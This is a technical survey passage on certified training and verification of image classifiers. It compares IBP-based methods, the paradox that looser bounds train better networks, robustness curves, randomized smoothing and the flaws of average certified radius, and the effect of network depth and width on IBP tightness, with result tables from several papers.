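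The verifier has to handle unstable neurons, the ReLUs that can be on or off depending on the perturbation. Counting them exactly is intractable, so Mao and colleagues estimated a lower bound by sampling 50 perturbations per image and counting the neurons that switched, and took an upper bound from IBP. The table gives both bounds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, along with the share of test images that IBP alone certifies.

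| Method | Unstable neurons, sampled (%) | Unstable neurons, IBP bound (%) | Certified by IBP alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 49.92 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.72 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 |

The MTL-IBP network has the most unstable neurons by either count, and the best certified accuracy after complete verification. About 1.5% to 3.4% of its neurons are unstable, still few enough for branch and bound to handle most of the images it needs to. The two estimates also differ much more than they do for the IBP network, so IBP approximates this network poorly.

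The number of unstable neurons doesn't by itself explain the results at the larger radius. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, training at a larger radius did not necessarily reduce the share of unstable neurons. But in the published MTL-IBP results that Kaulen and colleagues list, complete verification gains about 12 percentage points over an incomplete check at 2/255 and only 0.8 points (34.64% to 35.44%) at 8/255. An incomplete check, which takes less compute, can therefore certify the best-scoring network at 8/255 almost as well.

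### The same split in the tuned settings

MTL-IBP, SABR and TAPS each have a setting that determines how close they are to plain IBP. For MTL-IBP it is the weight α on the IBP loss, and for SABR the ratio λ between the small box and the full ball. Either method turns into IBP training when its setting is 1. For TAPS it is the number of ReLU layers at the end of the network that the attack handles in place of IBP. CTBench's best networks used these values:

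| Setting | MTL-IBP: α | SABR: λ | TAPS: layers left to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 3 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 |

The settings of all three methods move closer to IBP from the smaller to the larger radius on the same dataset, and by more than the change in radius alone. For the 2/255 benchmark, SABR was trained at 3/255 with a box of radius 0.3/255. At 8/255, the box radius was 5.6/255, almost 19 times as large, although the test radius was only four times as large. With settings this close to IBP, large gaps between the scores would be surprising.

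Part of this pattern was built into the search. Mao and colleagues tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for α at the small radii and only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the large ones, and they largely kept the original papers' values for λ and the TAPS split. Those papers had found through their own tuning that small radii need less regularisation, so the choice of α ranges isn't arbitrary, but CTBench doesn't test it independently. The best α at 2/255 might also be below 0.01, the lowest value in the search.

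The weight penalty is a small exception to the rule that larger radii need more constraint. For IBP at 2/255, a light penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%. At 8/255, the same penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%, and the best networks for all six methods used no penalty. A likely reason is that IBP training at 8/255 already restricts the weights enough.

### Training at a larger radius than the test radius

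CTBench trained some of its networks at a larger radius than the one in the benchmark. The usual reason is presumably that margins tend to be smaller on test images than on training images, so a network that only just meets its target in training will miss it on many new images. On the toy classifier, raising the constant until IBP's bound reaches zero at ε = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.05 at ε = 0.2. The drawback is that training at the larger radius constrains the weights more strictly.

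How much a larger training radius tightens the training constraint depends on the method, so a radius that suits one method can't simply be copied to another. For IBP, the training radius sets the size of the box, which determines the whole constraint. For SABR with λ = 0.1, going from 2/255 to 3/255 enlarges the box only from 0.2/255 to 0.3/255 and mainly lets the attack search further out. MTL-IBP can use different radii for the attack and the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench ran MTL-IBP's attack over twice that radius while computing the IBP loss at 2/255.

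*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) tried several training radii for each test radius on MNIST, with five kinds of bound in the training loss. On the convolutional network, the best training radius for a test radius of 0.1 was 0.2 for IBP and two other bounds, 0.1 for another and 0.3 for the last. For a test radius of 0.3, it was 0.3 for all five. Training only at the test radius would have left four of the five under-tuned at 0.1 and none at 0.3.

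Mao and colleagues tuned the training radius only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, choosing among 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius. They fixed it at twice the test radius for MNIST at 0.1 and at the test radius everywhere else. Kaulen and colleagues included it in their search for every method and dataset. It was one of the more influential settings for SABR on every benchmark they analysed, and for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, where larger values gave higher certified accuracy.

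On TinyImageNet, their best MTL-IBP network reached 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 27.73% in CTBench. They name scaled radii and a smaller α as the most important differences. At 8/255, tuning the training radius along with everything else barely changed IBP's certified accuracy (35.35% against 35.28%) but raised its natural accuracy by about 2.5 points.

### The paradox of certified training

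If IBP's loose bounds do the damage, a tighter bound in the training loss looks like the natural remedy. Jovanović and colleagues compared IBP with four tighter relaxations, which are methods of enclosing what a ReLU can do in a shape that is easier to compute with:

- **hBox** uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear relations everywhere else.
- **DeepZ** encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.
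- **CROWN** uses the same upper line and picks the lower one, flat or sloped, case by case.
- **CROWN-IBP (R)** computes the inner layers with IBP and only the output with CROWN.

They measured tightness on a normally trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images that each relaxation certified as the radius grew and computing the area under the curve. They then trained networks with each relaxation. The table gives these networks' certified accuracy in per cent at three test radii, for a small convolutional network and a fully connected one.

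| Relaxation | Tightness | Conv., 0.1 | Conv., 0.2 | Conv., 0.3 | Full, 0.1 | Full, 0.2 | Full, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 74.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 76.6 | 57.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 93.4 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 90.6 | 80.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 94.9 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 64.2 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 70.2 | 91.6 | 80.6 | 57.3 |

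At a radius of 0.3, the loosest relaxation, IBP, trains the best network in both architectures. Jovanović and colleagues base their main comparison on large radii such as this one, but their complete results show that this paradox depends on the radius. At 0.1, DeepZ, a tighter relaxation, beats IBP on both networks. At 0.2, it beats IBP on one and loses on the other.

IBP's lead at 0.3 is reliable on the convolutional network, where its mean over ten seeds is 86.1%. On the fully connected network, its 74.0% is the best of ten seeds, and the mean is 70.7%, about level with CROWN-IBP (R). A stronger verifier might also change the results a little, since each relaxation had to certify the networks trained with it. Certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, which on the convolutional network at 0.3 is 84.3% for CROWN and 84.5% for CROWN-IBP (R), so no verifier could put either ahead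 of IBP. A stronger verifier could still put DeepZ or hBox ahead, since their adversarial accuracies are 87.0% and 87.9%.

The result is a failure of optimisation. If relaxation A certifies everything that relaxation B does on any network, then A certifies at least as much as B on the weights that maximise B's certified accuracy, so the best score achievable with A can't be lower than B's. hBox certifies everything that IBP does, yet it scores 83.7% against IBP's 86.8%. Gradient descent therefore failed to find existing weights on which hBox would score at least 86.8%.

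Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Consider the output 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable parameter w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives this value. CROWN also gives 1 while w is zero or negative, because it uses the flat lower line. When w becomes positive, CROWN switches to the sloped line and gives w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0. The gradient to the left of the jump does not reflect this drop. hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) also have jumps, while IBP and DeepZ have none.

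They call the other property sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. The slope of DeepZ's lines is u/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. Both bounds depend on the weights, so the slope is a ratio of functions of the weights, and each further layer makes the dependence more complicated. When only the first layer's weights move, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in the size of the step, while DeepZ's and CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials. They give a worst-case formula by which the degree can reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

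The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU by a set amount, smoothly in one version and with jumps in others. The versions with jumps were never looser than the smooth one. With moderate widening, the smooth version trained a network with 80.0% certified accuracy, a version with few jumps reached 81.8%, and the one with the most jumps reached 57.0%. With very little widening, the jumps made no clear difference. So discontinuity can greatly reduce certified accuracy, but its effect depends on the setting, and the researchers say they cannot quantify each property's contribution.

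Both properties have an effect only at unstable ReLUs, because these relaxations are exact on stable ones. A larger radius tends to make more ReLUs unstable, at least early in training, which would explain why the tighter relaxations remain competitive at a radius of 0.1 but do much worse at 0.3.

In more recent results on CIFAR-10, the better method also depends on the radius. In CTBench, CROWN-IBP beats IBP by 1.1 points at 2/255 and loses by 2.7 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues used a search to set the weight that the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds keep at the end of training. The settings it found for high certified accuracy gave these bounds a large weight at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. The retuned CROWN-IBP network at 2/255 reaches 60.94% certified and 76.33% natural accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. On this evidence, the claim that looser bounds train better networks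 holds mainly at large radii.

Several groups have tried to get around the paradox. In 2024, Balauca and colleagues proposed overcoming it with Gaussian smoothing, but a year later Mao and colleagues, including Balauca, still judged IBP's boxes the most effective approximation for training. SABR and MTL-IBP avoid the problem by keeping IBP's well-behaved bounds but applying them to a smaller box (SABR) or giving them a smaller weight (MTL-IBP). At 2/255 this works better than tightening the bound. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network has a certified accuracy of 64.44%, 3.5 points above their best CROWN-IBP result. At 8/255 neither this approach nor tightening the bound has clearly improved certified accuracy over IBP.

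## Should methods be compared at one radius or over many?

Certified accuracy at 2/255 is a poor guide to how a method does at 8/255, and most papers report nothing between the standard radii. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, five for a handful, and five for the whole range. Of these last five, three analysed randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every input anyway.

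### Robustness curves and why they cross

Risse and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by their robustness curves. For every radius ε, the curve gives the share of inputs for which some perturbation of size at most ε leads to a wrong answer:

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y).

Here f is the classifier, y is the true class, and d is the distance in the chosen norm. R(0) is the ordinary error rate, and 1 − R(ε) is the true robust accuracy at ε. The curve shows how the inputs' distances from the decision boundary are distributed, so it never falls as ε grows.

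Two curves cross when one classifier has more inputs very close to its boundary and the other has more at a moderate distance. Suppose classifier A has half of its images at distance 0.5 from the boundary and half at distance 5, while B has all of them at distance 1.5. At radius 1, B is robust on every image and A on half, but at radius 2, B is robust on none and A still on half. A paper that reports only one of these radii would hide this reversal in the ranking.

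Such crossings can occur at any radii. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower robust error at every radius in one list and the second has lower robust error at every radius in the other. Their construction places the inputs on a line, with a wide gap between one class on the left and the other on the right. The first classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the gap and the second's is at the right edge. At radii smaller than the gap, the first classifier's error curve depends only on the left-hand inputs and the second's only on the right-hand inputs. One can therefore arrange the two sets of inputs independently to make the curves cross as often as needed.

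The robustness curves of real networks also cross. Risse and colleagues attacked published CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three ℓ∞ radii. The table shows adversarial accuracy in per cent, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| MMR + AT (adversarial training that also enlarges margins) | 58 | 37 | 16 |
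| KW (an early certified-training method) | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| MMR-UNIV (enlarges margins in several norms at once) | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Its one-point deficit against MMR-UNIV at the largest radius means little, but it goes from five points ahead of KW to 19 behind, which is a substantial change. These figures are upper bounds from attacks on small networks with two convolutional layers, so they don't show that certified accuracies would cross at the same radii. The MMR + AT network was also trained for 2/255, so the test at 8/255 uses a larger radius than it was trained for.

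The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the ℓp distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Switching norms multiplies all these distances by one constant, which stretches the classifier's curve along the radius axis. The constant depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can cross in one norm but not in another. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with MMR + AT for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 was more robust than the MMR-UNIV network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but less robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

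Error curves can also show whether training is fitted too narrowly to the benchmark. A method can score well at ε by moving the decision boundary just beyond ε for as many inputs as possible, with no benefit at slightly larger radii. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the error curves of networks trained for a radius of 0.1 change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues call this a possible sign of overfitting to the radius.

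### One curve for each noise level

One run of randomized smoothing gives a curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the early CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, giving the percentage certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii for four noise levels σ.

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
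|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

More noise lowers the start of the curve and extends it to larger radii. Since the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), an image needs a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ) to be certified at radius r. At a radius of 0.25, that is 98% for σ = 0.12, 84% for σ = 0.25, 69% for σ = 0.50 and 60% for σ = 1.00. So more noise reduces the agreement needed among the votes, but it also hides more of each image. The zeros occur because the finite number of noisy copies limits the radius to about 3.8σ in the usual setup.

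More noise eventually stops helping, even for certifying large radii. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes this to the limited size of the region that the original network assigns to a class. Once the noise is wide compared with that region, most noisy copies of an input fall outside it, so the class loses its majority and the certified radius drops to zero.

Papers often summarise such a table by taking the best entry in each column, which here gives 81, 60, 43, 32, 23, 14 and 10%. Salman and colleagues call this the upper envelope, and they compute it for their own method over a grid of noise levels and training settings. The envelope here combines results from all four classifiers, and no single classifier comes close to it across all the radii. The one with 81% natural accuracy certifies nothing at radius 0.5, and the one with 10% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 classifies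 fewer than half of the unperturbed images correctly.

Choosing the best noise level σ for each image after certification is not a valid way to build the envelope. A certificate for σ = 0.25 assumes that the classifier uses σ = 0.25 on every altered version of the image. If σ depends on the input, an attacker's version may get a different σ, and the proof no longer applies. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, note that early attempts to vary σ by input usually broke the guarantee in this way, and that later attempts have found sound methods but leave room for improvement.

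The envelope measures how well a training method can do when the user fixes the radius first and then builds a classifier for it. The deterministic benchmarks measure the same thing when they use separate networks trained for 2/255 and 8/255. Assessing a single deployed classifier requires its own curve. Salman and colleagues plot the envelope, the best results for each noise level, and the curve of one representative network for each level, so readers can assess both the training method and individual classifiers.

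Two methods' certified-accuracy curves can cross even when the noise level is fixed. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, smoothed ensembles of five networks and compared two ways of combining their votes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a version that takes a geometric median of the networks' outputs certified 51% of images at radius 0.5 and 31% at 0.75. A version that weights each network by its certified accuracy, and also varies the noise between networks in training, certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 36% at 0.75.

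### Average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) reduces the curve of certified accuracy against radius to one number. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve. Two different curves can have similar areas. Suppose one classifier has a certified radius of exactly 0.5 on every image, and another has a certified radius of 3.0 on 20% of images and zero on the rest. The first has an ACR of 0.5 and the second has an ACR of 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, so the second ranks higher even though it gives no guarantee for 80% of images.

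Sun and colleagues criticize this measure by proving that a classifier that ignores its input can reach any ACR. A classifier that always predicts the most common of K classes gives the same answer under any noise, so its true vote share is 1. A test with failure probability α on N noisy copies of an image certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), which grows without limit as N increases. At least 1/K of the images belong to the predicted class, so the ACR is at least 1/K times this radius.

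The constant classifier isn't competitive at the usual noise levels and sample sizes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image, it has a radius of 3.8 on a tenth of the images and hence an ACR of 0.38, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training on noisy images. It would need about 150 million copies per image to match that. Raising σ takes much less computation. At σ = 2.25 and the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR would be about 0.86, higher than any CIFAR-10 result that Sun and colleagues report.

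The sample size can also change which classifier has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1. One is a constant classifier on two equally common classes, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other has a vote share of 0.9 for the right class on every image. With 50 copies, the constant classifier leads by 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 it trails by 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it leads again, by 0.913 to 0.909. It also leads at every larger sample size.

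This happens because the certified radius rises steeply as the vote share approaches 1. Raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with a vote share below one half contributes nothing, so a method gains nothing by raising that share from 0.1 to 0.4.

To see whether this has affected research, Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them trained or designed their own networks and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The table of CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 shows what relying on ACR can conceal. Gaussian training, the ordinary method, adds noise to the training images. Consistency penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image, and CAT-RS uses different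 losses for easy and hard images.

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

ACR rises by 35% from the first row to the last, while accuracy at radius 0 falls by more than nine points. The gains at radii of 0.5 and above are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which radii matter to the user, and using ACR settles that choice implicitly.

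The last row is a method they designed to exploit the measure. It starts with Gaussian training and, partway through, discards the training images with a low vote share. It then samples the remaining images with larger certified radii more often, and searches for noise that makes the network fail on easy images. At σ = 1.0 it discarded 42% of the training set and still had the best ACR of the seven methods compared, 0.844 against 0.815 for CAT-RS. Its leads at the two lower noise levels were only 0.002 and 0.003. Over three runs, its mean at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. On ImageNet it didn't come first, but it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training.

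So a method can reach a leading ACR while ignoring many hard images, but it is less clear whether ignoring them lowers natural accuracy. When Sun and colleagues applied only the discarding step at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, natural accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the Gaussian figure and certified accuracy at larger radii improved. Most of the loss in natural accuracy at these noise levels came with the search for harmful noise. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered natural accuracy by 4.7 points.

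Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When every method uses the same number of copies and the same confidence, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius (the upper envelope). When these settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, estimated from a large sample. A reader can then work out the certified accuracy for any smaller budget without running the network. For example, at σ = 1 with 100 copies and 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share of about 0.81. Their network reaches this share on 31.6% of images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy at that radius.

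Comparing distributions of vote shares solves the problem of sample size, but the curves can still cross, because at a fixed σ the distribution is the accuracy curve with the radius relabelled as a vote share. One network is better than another under every budget only if more of its images exceed each share from 0.5 to 1, and often neither network meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR is the worst of those compared for shares below 0.75. Vote shares must be converted back to radii before comparing networks with different σ, since the same share certifies a larger radius under more noise.

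### What makes a radius meaningful?

When curves cross, a user has to decide which radii matter. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons in the literature for the usual radii. They suggest starting from the distance between classes, measured as the smallest difference between two images with different labels.

This distance limits the radius at which a classifier can be both correct and robust. If two images of different classes are d apart, the image halfway between them is within d/2 of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't be both correct and robust on the pair at radius d/2. The conflict therefore begins at half the distance between the images, although Risse and colleagues place it at the full distance. The table uses their smallest ℓ∞ distances, on a scale from 0 to 1.

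| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Largest standard radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (about 34/255) | 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 (about 34/255) | 1/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (about 9/255) | none in CTBench |

The standard radii are all below the limit. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is less than a quarter of the limit, so overlap between classes doesn't explain why the best certified accuracy at that radius is only about 35%. For traffic signs, 8/255 would be close to the limit. Risse and colleagues measured subsets of the data, and larger samples may contain closer pairs. The limit only rules out radii that are too large, so it is not a reason to prefer 8/255 to 2/255.

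Researchers usually justify a radius informally by saying that changes that small are hard to see. This fits 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where the colour changes are tiny, but not 0.3 on MNIST, which can turn a black pixel clearly grey. The better justification for 0.3 is that people can still read the digit. No single radius captures either idea well, because what people notice also depends on where and how an image changes. For example, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, even though it can change some pixels almost from black to white.

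Many of the other perturbation sizes were chosen by convention or for convenience. The CIFAR-10 radii are multiples of 1/255 because image files store colours in 256 levels. Salman and colleagues evaluated an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 because that ball contains every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. Sadig and colleagues used less noise on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because accuracy there was already low, so their choice reflects the limits of current methods rather than what an attacker might do.

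### The case for fixed radii

Even if the standard radii were chosen arbitrarily, fixing them lets readers compare new results with older ones and stops authors from choosing the radius at which their own method looks best. A paper that reports a curve can keep both advantages by including the standard radii.

Computing time is the stronger reason to compare at one radius. This applies mainly to methods that rely on a separate verifier, since smoothing and Lipschitz networks give certified accuracy at every radius without extra computation. A verifier can need days for a single radius, as it did for CTBench's MTL-IBP network. Further radii may take less time, because an image certified at one radius needs no check at smaller ones, and an image that an attack has broken needs none at larger ones. But a fair curve for the training method, rather than for one network, also needs new networks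 tuned for each radius.

Testing fewer images would free compute for extra radii. Salman and colleagues, following Cohen and colleagues, certified only 500 ImageNet images. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to separate STAPS from MTL-IBP at 2/255 but small enough to detect a crossing as large as the one between adversarial training and KW.

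## Why do depth and width change the result?

Almost all the deterministic results so far come from the standard seven-layer network, CNN7. A deeper or wider network could separate the classes better, but its size also affects how much precision IBP loses between input and output. Adding depth increases this loss far more than adding width, so the usual advice is to build wider networks rather than deeper ones.

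### How IBP error compounds

Suppose a network has two inputs and no ReLUs, and every layer has the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which turns the pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Two layers turn (a, b) into (2a, 2b), so if each input can move by ε, each output can move by 2ε.

IBP gets 4ε. After one layer, it correctly finds that a + b and a − b can each move by 2ε. They can't both do so at once, because a + b moves by 2ε only when both inputs move by ε in the same direction, which leaves a − b unchanged. The intervals don't capture this dependence, so the next layer adds 2ε to 2ε, and every further pair of layers repeats the error.

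| Layers | True movement of each output | Movement according to IBP | Propagation tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4ε | 16ε | 1/4 |
| 6 | 8ε | 64ε | 1/8 |

If the sign of the first output decides the class and the first input is 1, the classifier is robust at every radius below 1, whatever its depth. IBP can prove this only for radii below 1/2 with two layers, 1/4 with four and 1/8 with six. CROWN finds the exact radius at any depth, because it traces linear relations back to the input and this network has no ReLU to approximate. Using a tighter verifier after training can therefore recover some of the radius that IBP fails to certify, but all six of CTBench's certified-training methods use IBP bounds during training.

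Smaller weights don't make IBP's bound tighter. If every weight is halved, IBP's interval keeps the same width through every layer, but the true movement shrinks to ε/8 after six layers, so the tightness is still 1/8.

If all four weights equal 1, IBP's bounds are exact at any depth, because no terms cancel. However, both outputs equal a multiple of a + b, so the network can't separate two classes that differ in a − b. IBP training favours such weights.

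### Which networks lose nothing?

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, turned this observation into a theory. They study deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices W₁ to W_L without ReLUs. For an input box with half-widths ε, the half-widths of the output boxes are

optimal: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε  and  IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε.

The optimal box multiplies the matrices first and then takes absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values layer by layer, which prevents this cancellation. The two boxes are the same for every input if, for each pair of input coordinate and output, all the paths between them have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. Mao and colleagues prove this for two layers and note that the condition becomes stricter with more layers,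 because more paths must have the same sign.

Under this condition, if none of the weights is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix W₂W₁ determine all the others. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] breaks the condition because it has three positive entries and one negative entry, so no two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. A network with zero weights can. For example, one layer can copy the inputs while the other applies the matrix, but that network is equivalent to a single layer.

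### Depth and width before training

Certified training starts from random weights, where cancellation is severe. Mao and colleagues calculate the tightness of a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. They define it here as the average optimal width divided by the average IBP width. With d hidden units, it is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

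where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The square root arises because IBP adds up d absolute values, which grow in proportion to d, while a sum of d terms with random signs grows only in proportion to √d. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the tightness. At 500 units, about the size of CNN7's last hidden layer, it is 0.056.

For a network with L layers, the tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With 500 units in each hidden layer, this bound is 0.056 for two or three layers, 0.0031 for four or five, and 0.00018 for six or seven. Going from two layers to four at this width lowers the bound by a factor of about 18, while quadrupling the width of a two-layer network halves it.

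ReLUs have little effect on this result. In a wide two-layer network, they raise tightness by a factor of √2 because about half of the units are off, which leaves fewer terms to cancel. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the predicted 1.414. Mao and colleagues also found that tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth in untrained CNN7-style networks for CIFAR-10.

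These results apply to networks with random weights, before training. Training changes the weights, so the tightness of the bounds may change too. The argument for preferring width is that a deep network starts with more cancellation than a wide one, so training must restrict its weights more to remove it.

### What happens during training

Mao and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that IBP training tends to raise tightness. The network must be linear, its inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and IBP must overestimate the effect of every input on every output by the same factor. Small changes to the weights must also alter IBP's widths proportionally far more than the true widths. A ratio of 1 + 4M is enough, where M is the largest sum of absolute end-to-end weights into a single output, so a ratio of nine is enough when M = 2.

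Under these assumptions, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by IBP's box (the IBP loss minus the ordinary loss on the clean input) can't lower the tightness. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary loss, which IBP training also has to reduce, and reducing it may lower the tightness. The authors have formalised their proofs in Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, so the main doubt is whether real networks come close to meeting the assumptions.

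Measurements support the conclusion even where its assumptions fail. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tightness was 0.001 at 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255 with PGD training, compared with 0.803 and 0.977 with IBP training. Training can therefore undo nearly all of the cancellation in a shallow network, but IBP gave lower natural accuracy at 2/255 than PGD (63.0% versus 81.2%).

Their last theorem concerns a narrow layer in the middle of a network. Suppose the data have d coordinates but vary in only k directions. One linear layer can compress each point to k numbers and another can recover it perfectly, but a box around the point grows. When the directions are randomly oriented and d is large, IBP enlarges the box by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the optimal box grows by a factor of about √(2k/π). With k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. If the middle layer has d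 units, the network can copy its input, and the box doesn't grow.

Mao and colleagues conclude that trained networks need enough width. The theorem only partly supports this. It shows that a bottleneck is harmful, but it doesn't predict a steady gain from each extra unit, because the enlargement gets worse as k rises and disappears only once the layer is wide enough to copy everything.

### The experiments behind the advice

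To test depth, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The share of training images that IBP alone could certify rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. They argue that beyond seven layers, training has to restrict the weights so heavily that the restriction cancels out the benefit of the extra capacity.

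They then kept seven layers and varied the width from half to 16 times that of CNN7. As width increased, the certified share of training images rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness gradually fell. Both experiments use the training images and the weakest verifier, so they show how well a network can fit the IBP objective, but not which network would score best on new images under complete verification.

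The comparison on test images covers fewer widths. The table gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent before and after widening CNN7, using MN-BaB for certification with its usual 1,000 seconds per image. IBP-R adds IBP bounds to adversarial training as a mild penalty.

| Setting | Method | Increase in width | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | IBP | 4× | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 |
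| MNIST 0.1 | SABR | 4× | 98.99 → 98.99 | 98.20 → 98.32 |
| MNIST 0.3 | IBP | 4× | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
| MNIST 0.3 | SABR | 4× | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 2× | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP-R | 2× | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 2× | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 2× | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
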